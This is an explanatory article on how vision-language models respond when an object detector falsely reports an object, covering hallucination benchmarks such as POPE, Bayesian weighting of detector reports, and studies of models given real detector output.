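# How vision-language models respond when an object detector reports something the image does not show

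## Detectors, vision-language models and the ways to handle a contradiction

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and responds in text. Many systems that use one also run a detector, a separate computer-vision model that lists the objects in an image, and pass this list to the vision-language model along with the image. The list can contradict the image. For example, a security camera photographs an empty driveway at night, and the photo shows only wet asphalt, a closed garage door and a lamp above it. The detector reports "person, 0.82". The system then prompts the vision-language model to describe the scene, giving it both the photo and the false detection.

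The detector's entry is a false positive, a detection of an object that is not in the image. The opposite error, failing to report an object that is there, is a miss.

### What the detector reports

A typical detector uses a neural network to turn the image's pixels into a grid of numerical features. It uses these features to propose candidate boxes, often thousands, and to score each box for every kind of object it covers. The highest-scoring kind becomes the box's label. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so most detectors keep the highest-scoring box and drop those that overlap it heavily. Each remaining box has a label, four coordinates and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors choose from a fixed list of labels, while open-vocabulary detectors take the label as a text query and search the image for it.

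The operator also sets a threshold, and the detector discards every entry that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 lets the phantom person in the driveway through, while 0.9 removes it along with some real people in poor light. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *MissingBench-Verified*, using photos from which they had erased one part of an object, such as a drain hole. At a threshold of 0.3, the open-vocabulary detector OWLv2 correctly reported nothing on 83.8% of the edited photos, but it found the part in only 47.4% of the originals. When they lowered the threshold until it found the part in 80.5% of the originals, its accuracy on the edited photos fell to 41.5%. In one edited photo, OWLv2 labelled the hole the water comes out of as the missing drain hole, with a score of 0.2.

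A score of 0.82 therefore does not necessarily mean there is an 82% chance that a person is there. How often such entries are wrong depends on the detector and the scene. The detection report, meaning the detector's output as the vision-language model receives it, may not include the score.

### How image and report reach the model

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as a vision encoder, a language model and a network that aligns the two. The encoder commonly cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The aligning network converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. Software splits the text of the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces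 of words, and looks up a vector for each. The language model receives the image and text vectors as one sequence.

It then writes its answer one token at a time. In the notation of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, it draws each token $y_t$ from the distribution

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the image and prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The word "person" in a detection report belongs to $x$, exactly as the patches of empty asphalt do, and nothing in the formula ranks one above the other. Whatever priority the image has must come from training. And once the model has written "a person", those words join $y_{<t}$ and make a jacket or a direction of walking more likely to follow.

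Systems put the report into the text in several ways. The plainest is a list in the prompt:

> Objects detected: person (0.82), box [212, 98, 261, 240]. Describe the scene.

A system can also supply the report as a tool result, the output of a program that the model has called or appears to have called:

> {"tool": "detect_objects", "result": [{"label": "person", "score": 0.82, "box": [212, 98, 261, 240]}]}

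A tool result can arrive after the model has already answered, and the model must then either keep its answer or revise it.

Or the system writes a question that names the object, as some camera software does by filling the detector's label into a ready-made prompt:

> What is the person in the driveway doing?

This question contains a false presupposition, meaning that it takes something untrue for granted. It also leaves out the score, the box and any sign that a detector was involved, so a model that receives it can only reject the premise, not point to a faulty detector.

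### Four responses

Faced with the driveway photo and the false report, a model can answer in four ways.

- *Flagging*: the model states that the report and the image disagree. "The detector lists a person, but the driveway in this image is empty."
- *Silent correction*: the model answers from the image without mentioning that the report was wrong. "A wet, empty driveway at night, with a lamp lit above a closed garage door."
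- *Adoption*: the answer repeats the false report as fact. "There is a person in the driveway at night."
- *Elaboration*: the model adds details to the object that is not there. "A man in a dark hooded jacket is walking towards the garage."

Elaboration always includes adoption, since describing a man in a jacket means accepting the detector's report of a person. Flagging and silent correction are harder to tell apart. "No people are visible" contradicts the report without mentioning it, so it can only warn a reader who has seen the detector's alert. The differences matter a lot to someone who relies on the system. Flagging exposes the detector's error, whereas silent correction leaves the user with an alert and a description that contradict each other. Adoption makes one mistaken source look like two that agree, and elaboration can send someone looking for a man in a hooded jacket who doesn't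 exist.

A model can also adopt a detector's report for more than one reason. It may have a text bias, a tendency to follow text over the image when the two conflict. If it would have correctly described the driveway as empty without the report, it made a commission error, which means giving up a correct judgement because an automated aid contradicts it. Or it might have described a person in the driveway even without the report. Only a second run on the same image, without the report, can distinguish the last two cases.

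Many tests ask only a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a person in the image?" Models that flag the error and models that silently correct it both answer "No", while models that accept the report and models that would also invent details, such as the person's jacket, both answer "Yes". Two models could each answer "No" on 90 of 100 false reports and get the same score, even if one would warn the user all 90 times in a free description and the other never would. To tell them apart, researchers have to let the models write freely and then read or classify the responses.

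### Measuring object hallucination

Object hallucination is a model's claim that an image contains an object that is not there. Adoption and elaboration are object hallucinations that follow a false detector report. Models also hallucinate objects without a false report, and most tests measure only this kind of hallucination.

CHAIR, an early measure for captions, divides the number of hallucinated objects by the number of all objects mentioned. Li and colleagues found it unstable, because the score of LLaVA, an open model, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". CHAIR also matches words without regard to context. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a caption calls an empty park a great place for people, and CHAIR counts the people as hallucinated. This matching would also penalise a model for flagging a contradiction, because "The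 detector lists a person, but the driveway is empty" contains the word "person".

Li and colleagues proposed a yes/no test instead, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, or POPE. They took 500 images from MSCOCO, a photo collection with human annotations for 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. (They chose images with several annotated objects, so an empty driveway would not qualify.) POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they pick the absent objects:

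- The random version draws them by chance.
- The popular version takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- The adversarial version takes those that most often appear together with what the image does show. For a photo of a laptop and a keyboard, that might be a mouse.

The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "Yes" answers that are right, with recall $R$, the share of present objects that get a "Yes":

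$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Half of the objects are present, so a model that always answers "Yes" has $P = 0.5$, $R = 1$ and an F1 of about 67%. MultiModal-GPT did this on the popular and adversarial versions. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, fell from 88.7% on the random version to 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly answered "Yes" for about 16% of the absent objects in the random version and about 45% in the adversarial one. A false positive for a person in a driveway resembles the adversarial case, since people often stand in driveways.

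There is some evidence that these answers match what models write when they aren't asked about a particular object. InstructBLIP answered "No" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "No" for 1,445 and mentioned five. However, Li and colleagues ran this check without a false report in the prompt, and such a report could make a model's answers differ from its captions.

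For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 POPE images and found that 9.3% of the "Yes" labels and 1.7% of the "No" labels were wrong. More labels of both kinds were too ambiguous to settle. The objects wrongly listed as absent included people in the background or behind glass. This is a problem for a study of false detections, because a detector that correctly reported a person behind glass would be counted as wrong. Neuhaus and Hein also note that many models now score above 90% on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to distinguish between models. Researchers still use POPE, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) pairs it with a second set of 9,000 yes/no questions on other photos.

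POPE asks only whether objects exist. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, added questions about attributes, and asking such questions about an absent object would come closer to testing elaboration. But a model that agrees to a red jacket mentioned in the question has not invented the jacket itself. These questions also can't test whether a model would flag the contradiction, especially when the prompt restricts the answer, as does the version in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which ends with "Please answer yes or no."

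POPE can provide a baseline for a study of false detections, because the model is asked whether an object is present without being told that it is. If a model wrongly answers "Yes" for 10% of absent objects with no detector report and for 40% with a false one, the report accounts for 30 percentage points and the model's own tendency for the other 10.

### Hallucination without a false report

That baseline is still above zero in 2026. Chen and colleagues asked models to describe 5,000 MSCOCO photos in detail, with no detection report. By the CHAIR metric, 21.3% of the objects Qwen3.5-9B mentioned were hallucinated, as were 15.0% of those InternVL3.5-8B mentioned. These are small open models, and CHAIR's word matching probably inflates both figures.

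Guo and colleagues tested larger models on a harder kind of absence, a missing part of a familiar object. They collected 118 photos and erased one expected part from each, such as an aeroplane's engines, mostly with an image-editing model, and checked every result by eye. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. In a further condition, they inserted a simulated detector result listing the part as undetected, either before or after the model's first answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

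| Model | Original photo | Part erased, no report | Report before the answer | Report after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8 | 47.5 | 64.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1 | 48.3 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9 | 49.2 | 61.9 | 52.5 |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1 | 52.5 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
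| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 82.2 |

Even without a detector report, every model described the erased part as visible in at least 24% of the photos, and some elaborated on its attributes. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.2, and tools for cropping and adjusting the image barely helped the three models that had them. In one case, a model cropped the image to an aeroplane's tail, where the horizontal stabiliser was plainly missing, and attributed its absence to the crop.

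These rates probably overstate the risk for the driveway. Guo and colleagues chose parts that viewers strongly expect to see, and they argue that models accept an absence more easily when it is ordinary, as an empty driveway is. Their set is also small, and newer models may do better.

In the inserted reports, unlike in the driveway case, the detector is right and the model's own impression is wrong. The reports raised accuracy for nine of the ten models in each position, but often only slightly, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the hallucinations resist outside correction. The wording of the reports may have contributed to the small gains. The simulated result gave "undetected" with low confidence. Guo and colleagues meant that the detector had found nothing, but a model could as easily take it to mean that the detector was unsure. The result is also hard to extend to false positives.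 A model that keeps its own wrong answer despite a true "undetected" might also keep a correct one despite a false "person, 0.82", or it might defer more readily to a report that something is there.

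## How much a detector's report should be believed

A vision-language model that overrides a detector is sometimes wrong to do so. Whether it should depends on how common the object is, how often the detector errs and how well the model itself can see. Bayes' rule combines these. Let $D$ mean that a dog is in the frame, $r$ that the detector reports one, and $v$ what the model sees when it looks at the image without the report. If the detector and the model err independently, then

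$$\frac{P(D \mid r, v)}{P(\neg D \mid r, v)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r \mid \neg D)} \times \frac{P(v \mid D)}{P(v \mid \neg D)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of a dog given both pieces of evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before considering either piece. The other two factors are likelihood ratios, each giving how many times more often one piece of evidence occurs with a dog than without one. Independence here means that among frames with a dog, and also among frames without one, knowing the detector's answer doesn't help predict the model's.

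### A worked example

In an invented example, a garden camera records 1,000 frames, 20 of which contain a dog. The detector finds the dog in 90% of those 20, which gives 18 true reports. It also reports a dog in 5% of the 980 dogless frames, which gives 49 false reports. Only 18 of the 67 reports, or about 27%, are right, even though the detector is quite accurate on each kind of frame, because dogless frames are 49 times as common.

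Given the same frames, the model detects a dog in 95% of those that have one and in 3% of those that don't. Among the 67 frames where the detector reported a dog, that makes about 17.1 correct detections and 1.5 mistaken ones. The chance that a dog is there rises to about 92% if the model also detects one and falls to about 2% if it doesn't. In the second case, the model has good grounds to contradict the report.

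The same detector and model deserve different amounts of trust in a different garden:

| Frames with a dog, per 1,000 | Chance of a dog after a report | Report, and the model sees a dog | Report, but the model sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 27% | 92% | 2% |
| 200 | 82% | 99% | 19% |
| 500 | 95% | 99.8% | 48% |

In the last row, a model that sees no dog and flatly denies the report will be wrong about half the time. The best answer there is that the detector reports a dog but the model can't find one. If every report in a test is false, a model that ignores detectors altogether gets a perfect score, although it would do badly when the reports are true. A fair test also needs true reports, including some of objects the model would have missed on its own.

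Engineers already use this rule to merge detectors. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, combined detections from an ordinary camera and a thermal one. For a label $y$ and two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$, they multiply the two probabilities and divide by the prior:

$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_1)\,P(y \mid x_2)}{P(y)}.$$

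In the garden with 20 dogs, the detector's report alone makes a dog 27% likely, and the model's sighting alone makes it 39% likely. Each is more likely wrong than right, but together they make a dog 92% likely, because each raised the probability from a prior of only 2%. Multiplying the two odds without dividing by the prior odds counts the rarity of dogs twice and gives only 19%.

### When the detector and the model make the same mistake

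A detector and a vision-language model usually work from the same pixels, unlike an ordinary camera and a thermal one, which record light and heat. A bush that looks like a dog at dusk may therefore mislead both the detector and the model. Suppose that whatever fooled the detector also fools the model in 40% of false alarms. The model then sees a dog in about 20 of the 49 false reports instead of 1.5, and when the two agree that there is a dog, they are right only about 47% of the time. Disagreement remains informative, because the chance of a dog is still only about 3% when the model sees none.

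The model's overall error rate wouldn't reveal this problem. A model that sees a dog in 3% of dogless frames makes about 29 mistakes in 980 such frames, and 20 of those could be in the 49 frames where the detector also falsely reports a dog. Someone who tested the model separately would measure the 3% and expect that when the model and detector both report a dog, there is one 92% of the time.

The report can also cause the overlap. The formula assumes that the model looks at the image without the report. If the model reads the report first and repeats it whatever the image shows, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the chance of a dog at 27%.

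There is good evidence that vision systems share errors, but it doesn't come from comparing detectors with vision-language models. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a web-scale image collection for photos in which vision-language models report an absent object. They collected 1,341 photos that had misled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. Four other models wrongly answered "Yes" on 23% to 59% of these photos, compared with 3% to 7% of POPE's absent objects. The 40% in the example falls within the 23% to 59% range, but that range measures errors that vision-language models share with one another. DASH kept only photos in which a detector had not found the object, so it can't be used to estimate how often a detector's false alarm also misleads a model.

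Detectors also share some errors with one another. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and Detic, on the same text prompts, which 16 people wrote for 507 objects in video frames. Each detector located the object on about 23% of attempts. If their errors were independent, both would have failed on about 59% of attempts, but both failed on 65%. These failures were misses rather than false alarms, and a badly worded prompt would hurt both detectors.

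Checking a model's report with a different model seems to be more useful than asking the same model again. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, had GPT-6.1 click on targets in screenshots. A second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 17% of its misses, while a cheaper, different model exposed 61% but also flagged more items. Disagreement can reveal that at least one of two reports is wrong, but they prove that the outputs alone can't in general establish which one, because two different scenes can produce the same outputs. A model can therefore have good reason to flag a contradiction it can't resolve.

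### Tractors found on dogs

For some detectors, the 5% false-alarm rate in the example is far too low. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026) studied what open-vocabulary detectors do when the prompt names something that isn't in the image, in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*. Given a photo of a golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", Grounding DINO drew a box labelled "tractor" on the dog with high confidence. Standard benchmarks hide such errors because nearly all their images contain at least one of the objects in the prompt, whereas most images from a security camera contain none.

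Ruis and colleagues used LVIS, a photo collection covering 1,203 kinds of object. For each photo, the LVIS annotators had listed some objects they had confirmed were absent. The researchers prompted each detector with one absent object at a time and counted every box above the confidence threshold as a false positive. At a threshold of 0.25, one version of the detector LLMDet produced an average of 2.4 false boxes per prompt.

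They then raised the threshold until each detector produced only 0.05 false boxes per absent object per image, and measured how well it still found the objects that were present. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and ranks correct boxes above wrong ones. A dash means they did not apply their remedy to that detector.

| Detector | Design | No limit on false boxes | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.05, with remedy |
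|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.349 |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.407 | 0.148 | 0.306 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.152 |
| GLIP Swin-T | Early fusion | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.229 |
| OV-DINO Swin-T | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | – |
| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | – |

The two designs explain most of the difference. A late-interaction detector processes the image and the prompt separately and compares the results at the end. An early-fusion detector mixes the prompt's words into the image features while processing the image. It does this with attention, which gives each part of the image a weighted blend of the words, and the weights can't all be zero. If "tractor" is the only object in the prompt, every part of the image, including the dog, takes in some of that word. The detector's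 last stage then finds an object with "tractor" mixed into its features. The false tractor usually disappears when the prompt also names something present, such as grass, but adding more absent objects doesn't help.

Two other results fit this account. Common and rare objects produced false boxes equally often, about 2.3 per image, so an object's familiarity makes little difference. Images with more medium-sized and large objects tended to produce more false boxes, as one would expect if the detector first finds any object and then attaches whatever label the prompt offers.

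The remedy is to give the detector a label for regions that match none of the objects named in the prompt. Ruis and colleagues add meaningless tokens, called attention sinks, to the prompt and treat them as extra kinds of object. Much of the stray attention goes to these tokens, and the software discards any box labelled with one. This needs no retraining, but the best tokens differ between detectors, and late-interaction detectors still perform better at the strictest limits. Training on absent objects seems to help only with the objects and images used in that training. Newer versions of Grounding DINO were trained on many more such examples, but one still labelled a red panda as Jenga blocks.

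A vision-language model should have little trouble seeing that a retriever is not a tractor, so the independence assumption may be reasonable for this kind of false positive. But the errors that remained once the sinks were in place included a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel and a plain pumpkin labelled as a jack-o'-lantern, and a vision-language model could easily make those mistakes too. How much weight its agreement deserves therefore depends on the kind of detector and the kind of error.

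### What the score adds

A detector's confidence score may not show how far to believe its report. A higher score should mean a larger likelihood ratio, but Mumuni and Mumuni (2024), in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, found that Grounding DINO's false boxes often scored higher than its correct ones. They prompted it with phrases that matched nothing in medical and agricultural images, and even "lorem ipsum" produced several boxes. The false boxes tended to cover much of the image, so size was a better guide than score, though filtering by size works only where the real targets are small. On photos of diseased coffee leaves, they discarded every box larger than 12% of the image. This raised the overlap between the outlines drawn from the boxes and the true outlines from below 0.1 to between 0.68 and 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1.

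*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) reports that Grounding DINO gave small objects an average score of 0.18 and large ones 0.52 for the same form of query. The average score for large objects also fell from 0.40 to 0.19 when the query changed from the object's name, such as "a dog", to "an object". A score of 0.5 for a distant person may therefore be stronger evidence than 0.5 for a box that fills the frame. To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, an operator would have to count how often true and false boxes of similar size reach that score with the same detector and query. A vision-language model that receives only "person, 0.82" does not have those counts.

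### Deciding whether the object is really absent

A researcher must know what is in an image to call a detection false. Human labels are expensive, and many hallucination studies use a detector to decide that an object is absent. In DASH, Augustin and colleagues kept a photo only if the detector OWLv2 gave the object a confidence below 0.1. This low threshold discards usable photos but lets through few that contain the object. For PaliGemma, one of the models they studied, they checked by eye ten photos for each of 380 objects. The object was present in 5.2% of the photos, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

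POPE's human labels did much worse on the same check. PaliGemma had answered "Yes" to 137 questions about objects that the labels listed as absent. The object was present in 25.5% of these cases, and 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half were clear hallucinations. This is compatible with the low overall error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE's "No" labels, because a good model rarely hallucinates. A few wrong labels can therefore account for a large share of its apparent mistakes, and that share grows as models improve.

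Wrong "Yes" labels have the opposite effect, because a hallucination then counts as a correct answer. When Neuhaus and Hein rescored 17 models on corrected labels, false positives nearly doubled for most of them on POPE's random version and fell slightly on the adversarial version. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth in average F1. Label errors also distort tests of methods for catching a model's mistakes. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) tested a method for spotting boxes that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had drawn around the wrong object. The method scored 0.835 on items with confirmed labels and 0.563 on items with doubtful ones, where many of the supposed errors weren't the model's.

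Label errors especially affect a study of false detections, because it selects the cases in which the detector and the labels disagree. In the dog example, suppose annotators have marked 1,000 frames "no dog" and 20 of those labels are wrong. The same detector then produces 67 reports that contradict the labels, and 18 of them are right. A vision-language model whose answers did not depend on the reports would still find a dog in about 28% of these 67 frames, nearly always correctly, and the study would count those answers as adoption. A second run without the reports would show that the model gives the same answers either way.

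Using a second detector to check the first is risky if the two share errors, and a detector can't check its own reports at all. People can check them, but some cases have no clear answer. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024), an earlier correction of POPE, removed questions such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. Hidden objects raise a similar difficulty. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) ran a detector on real video. In almost every frame where something hid the target, the detector still reported it as present and put the box on another object of the same kind. Because the label is right, a yes-or-no question about whether such an object is in the image would count the report as correct, even though the box is on the wrong object.

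## Studies that pass on a real detector's output

Researchers who run a real detector and pass on whatever it reports test the vision-language model on the kinds of error a working system would produce, but they can't choose those errors. Misses come mixed with false positives, and both tend to occur on images that are also hard for the vision-language model. Most of these studies also measure only whether detections help on average, so readers often have to calculate the effect of a wrong report from the totals.

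### How answers change when the detector is wrong

The most direct comparison is in *From Pixels to Tokens* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The final version appeared in 2025, but its main model, MiniGPT-v2, dates from 2023, so the results describe an early open model, not current ones. Shang and colleagues asked the model the 3,000 questions in POPE's adversarial version twice, first with only the image and the question in the prompt, then with a list of the objects a detector had found added. Each listed object had a label and box coordinates but no confidence score. They then sorted the questions by whether the detector had been right about the object.

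| | Questions | Wrong answers without detections | Wrong answers with detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 2,704 | 308 (11.4%) | 97 (3.6%) |
| Detector wrong | 296 | 191 (64.5%) | 240 (81.1%) |
| All | 3,000 | 499 (16.6%) | 337 (11.2%) |

For the second run, the paper gives 2,670 correct answers where the detector was right. This must be a misprint, because it would bring the total to 3,063 questions instead of 3,000. The correct figure is probably 2,607, with two digits swapped, which fits both the total and the reported accuracy of 0.888. The percentages above assume 2,607.

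The detections helped overall because the detector was right nine times out of ten. On the 296 questions where it was wrong, MiniGPT-v2 answered 105 correctly without the detections and only 56 with them. At least 49 of the 105 right answers (47%) therefore became wrong. There may have been more of these commission errors, because any wrong answers that became right would offset them in the totals.

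Because the only possible answers are "Yes" and "No", a model and a detector that are both wrong on a question must have given the same answer. MiniGPT-v2 agreed with the detector on 86% of questions before it was given the detector's list and on 95% afterwards. It was right on only 56 of the 153 questions where it still disagreed. Copying the detector's answers would have given 90.1% accuracy, slightly better than the 88.8% MiniGPT-v2 reached with both the list and the image.

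The list cannot be blamed for all 240 wrong answers, though, because MiniGPT-v2 got 191 of those 296 questions wrong without it. One likely reason is that the detector used MiniGPT-v2's own image encoder, so the two shared errors. Another is that some of POPE's labels are wrong. If the label errors that Neuhaus and Hein found are equally common in this version, about 165 of its 3,000 labels are wrong. Some of the 296 detections counted as wrong were therefore probably right, and the true rate at which MiniGPT-v2 followed false detections could be higher or lower than 81%.

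### Separating false positives from misses

Shang and colleagues don't say how many of the 296 wrong detections were false positives and how many were misses. They do report precision and recall, and because POPE asks about 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects, these are enough to calculate how often each model made each kind of mistake. They tested two other models, and a tuned version of each, in the same way.

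| Model | Input | "Yes" to an absent object | "No" to a present object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | Image only | 153 | 347 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | With detections | 179 | 158 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | With detections, tuned | 125 | 174 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Image only | 133 | 312 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | With detections | 129 | 173 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | With detections, tuned | 130 | 164 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Image only | 1,224 | 46 |
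| MiniGPT-4 | With detections | 832 | 46 |
| MiniGPT-4 | With detections, tuned | 201 | 155 |

MiniGPT-v2 improved only because it missed fewer objects. It hallucinated slightly more often with the detector's list (11.9% of absent objects) than without it (10.2%). The increase is consistent with the model repeating some of the detector's false positives, but the totals can't prove that it did. LLaVA-1.5 also missed far fewer objects, and its hallucination rate hardly changed.

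MiniGPT-4 had a very different baseline, answering "Yes" to more than 80% of questions about absent objects. For such a model, the detection list is useful mainly because of what it omits. If a photo's list includes a table and two cups but no chair, that is evidence against a chair. With the lists, MiniGPT-4 produced about a third fewer hallucinations. The same kind of list can therefore increase hallucinations in one model and reduce them in another, and an average improvement doesn't show that a model handles false positives well.

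### Training a model to use detections

PATCH, a tuning method from Shang and colleagues, inserts 20 trainable vectors between the image and the detection list and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts only 81,920 numbers in total. The vectors start as an encoded instruction to answer "yes" or "no" based on the detection results. Shang and colleagues then train them on POPE-style questions about a different set of photos.

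On the test photos, tuning raised MiniGPT-v2's accuracy from 88.8% to 90.0% and cut its hallucinations from 179 to 125. Most of the improvement came from the detection list. When Shang and colleagues trained the same 20 vectors with no list in the prompt, accuracy was 82.6%, a little below the original model's. Placing the vectors after the list instead of before it lowered accuracy to 87.6% and, by the same arithmetic, raised the number of hallucinations to 224. The researchers suggest that MiniGPT-v2 then relied too much on the list and too little on the image.

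It isn't clear that tuning taught the model to reject false detections. The tuned model answered 2,701 questions correctly, and the detector alone was right on 2,704. A model that had learned to copy the detector more faithfully would score about the same as one that had learned to overrule it when it was wrong. Distinguishing the two would require a version of the first table for the tuned model, which the paper doesn't include.

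A second test in the paper comes closer to a contradiction by putting a false statement before each question, for example that there is definitely a bike in the image. MiniGPT-v2 did much worse on these questions, and adding detections to the prompt didn't solve the problem. The tuned version did well even with the strongest statements. But Shang and colleagues had tuned it on 80% of the same dataset, in which the added statements are always false, so it could have learned to disregard them without checking the image.

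Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared two heavier kinds of training in *From Training-Free to Adaptive*. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, also from 2023. The detector DINO supplied the objects, and a second program supplied any text it could read in the image. The prompt grouped the objects by kind, so two people appeared as "2 people" followed by the centre of each box. DINO discarded detections with a confidence below 0.3, and the prompt left out the scores of the rest.

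In the simplest condition, Jiao and colleagues gave this text to the existing LLaVA-1.5 model without further training. For retraining, they repeated the model's original training from the start, with detections included throughout. For fine-tuning, they added small modules to the existing model and trained them for one more pass through the data used to teach it to follow instructions, again with detections. They also tested the trained models without detections.

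| Condition | POPE score, 7B | POPE score, 13B | Average change over ten benchmarks, 7B | Average change over ten benchmarks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no detections | 85.9 | 85.9 | – | – |
| Detections, no training | 89.9 | 88.3 | +2.3% | −3.4% |
| Detections, retrained | 89.3 | 89.2 | +1.9% | +0.7% |
| Detections, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 88.8 | +4.0% | +3.3% |
| Retrained, detections withheld | 85.5 | 83.4 | – | – |
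| Fine-tuned, detections withheld | 86.0 | 85.3 | – | – |

On POPE, the untrained smaller model did best. POPE is an easy test of detector output because DINO was trained to detect the same 80 kinds of object that POPE's questions cover. The fine-tuned models did better on the other benchmarks, where many detections are irrelevant to the question. Jiao and colleagues think the untrained models couldn't filter out these detections. They found a similar pattern with Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, two other open models.

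The last two rows are more relevant to false detections than the headline scores. After retraining with a detection list always present, the larger model was worse at recognising objects without one, which leaves it with less evidence of its own to counter a false report. Fine-tuning almost avoided this problem, probably because the model had already learned to use the image before training included the lists.

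### Changing the detector

Jiao and colleagues also tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with a weaker detector, YOLOv5N, and a stronger one, YOLOv11L, which score 34.3 and 53.4 out of 100 on average precision. Without training, LLaVA-1.5 scored 86.3 on POPE with the weaker detector's reports and 87.9 with the stronger one's, compared with 85.9 on its own. After fine-tuning, the scores were 87.1 and 88.9. The weaker detector helped less but did no overall harm on this test. These scores are weak evidence about false positives in particular, because a detector can also get a low average precision by missing objects, and a missed object may do little damage if the model can see it anyway.

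The result was much worse with Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary detector that labelled a retriever as a tractor. Jiao and colleagues' software extracted the object names from each question and gave them to Grounding DINO as search text, so for a question about an absent chair, the detector searched for a chair. With these reports, the untrained model's POPE score fell to 73.5, more than 12 points below its score with no detector. The fine-tuned model scored 84.6, although its training had used only DINO.

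Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to Grounding DINO's low accuracy and don't separate its false boxes from its misses. False boxes seem likely to account for much of the drop, because half of POPE's questions name an absent object, and Ruis and colleagues found that Grounding DINO tends to return boxes for objects that aren't there. If so, the experiment is a large, unintended test of false positives, which the untrained LLaVA-1.5 failed.

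Fine-tuning recovered about 11 of the 12 lost points. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to filter out noise, but it may also have learned to give every report a little less weight. That would explain why, with DINO's mostly accurate reports, the fine-tuned smaller model scored a point lower than the same model without fine-tuning. The larger model doesn't show this pattern, and Jiao and colleagues don't report testing the larger model with Grounding DINO, so the evidence is inconclusive. Even after fine-tuning, the model did slightly worse with Grounding DINO's reports than the original did without any, so an operator with a detector this unreliable would have done better to leave it out.

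Jiao and colleagues also tried a detector that covers 1,203 kinds of object instead of 80. Even after fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse with it than with DINO on most of the benchmarks, including POPE. They attribute the lower scores to the many extra objects in the lists.

### When the model decides to call the detector

In newer systems, the model itself often decides when to run a detector. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) logged 15,782 tool calls by an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B, a far more recent model than LLaVA-1.5. The agent alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling one of six tools, which include two detectors (Grounding DINO and a variant for small objects) and a program that reads text. When it calls a detector, it receives the coordinates of the detected objects and a copy of the image with boxes drawn around them.

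Liu and colleagues made the agent answer a multiple-choice question just before and just after each tool call. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%. The other 78.3% of calls made no difference to whether the answer was right. Tool calls therefore had an immediate harmful effect almost as often as a helpful one, but these figures cover all six tools, and a right answer can turn wrong even after an accurate tool result.

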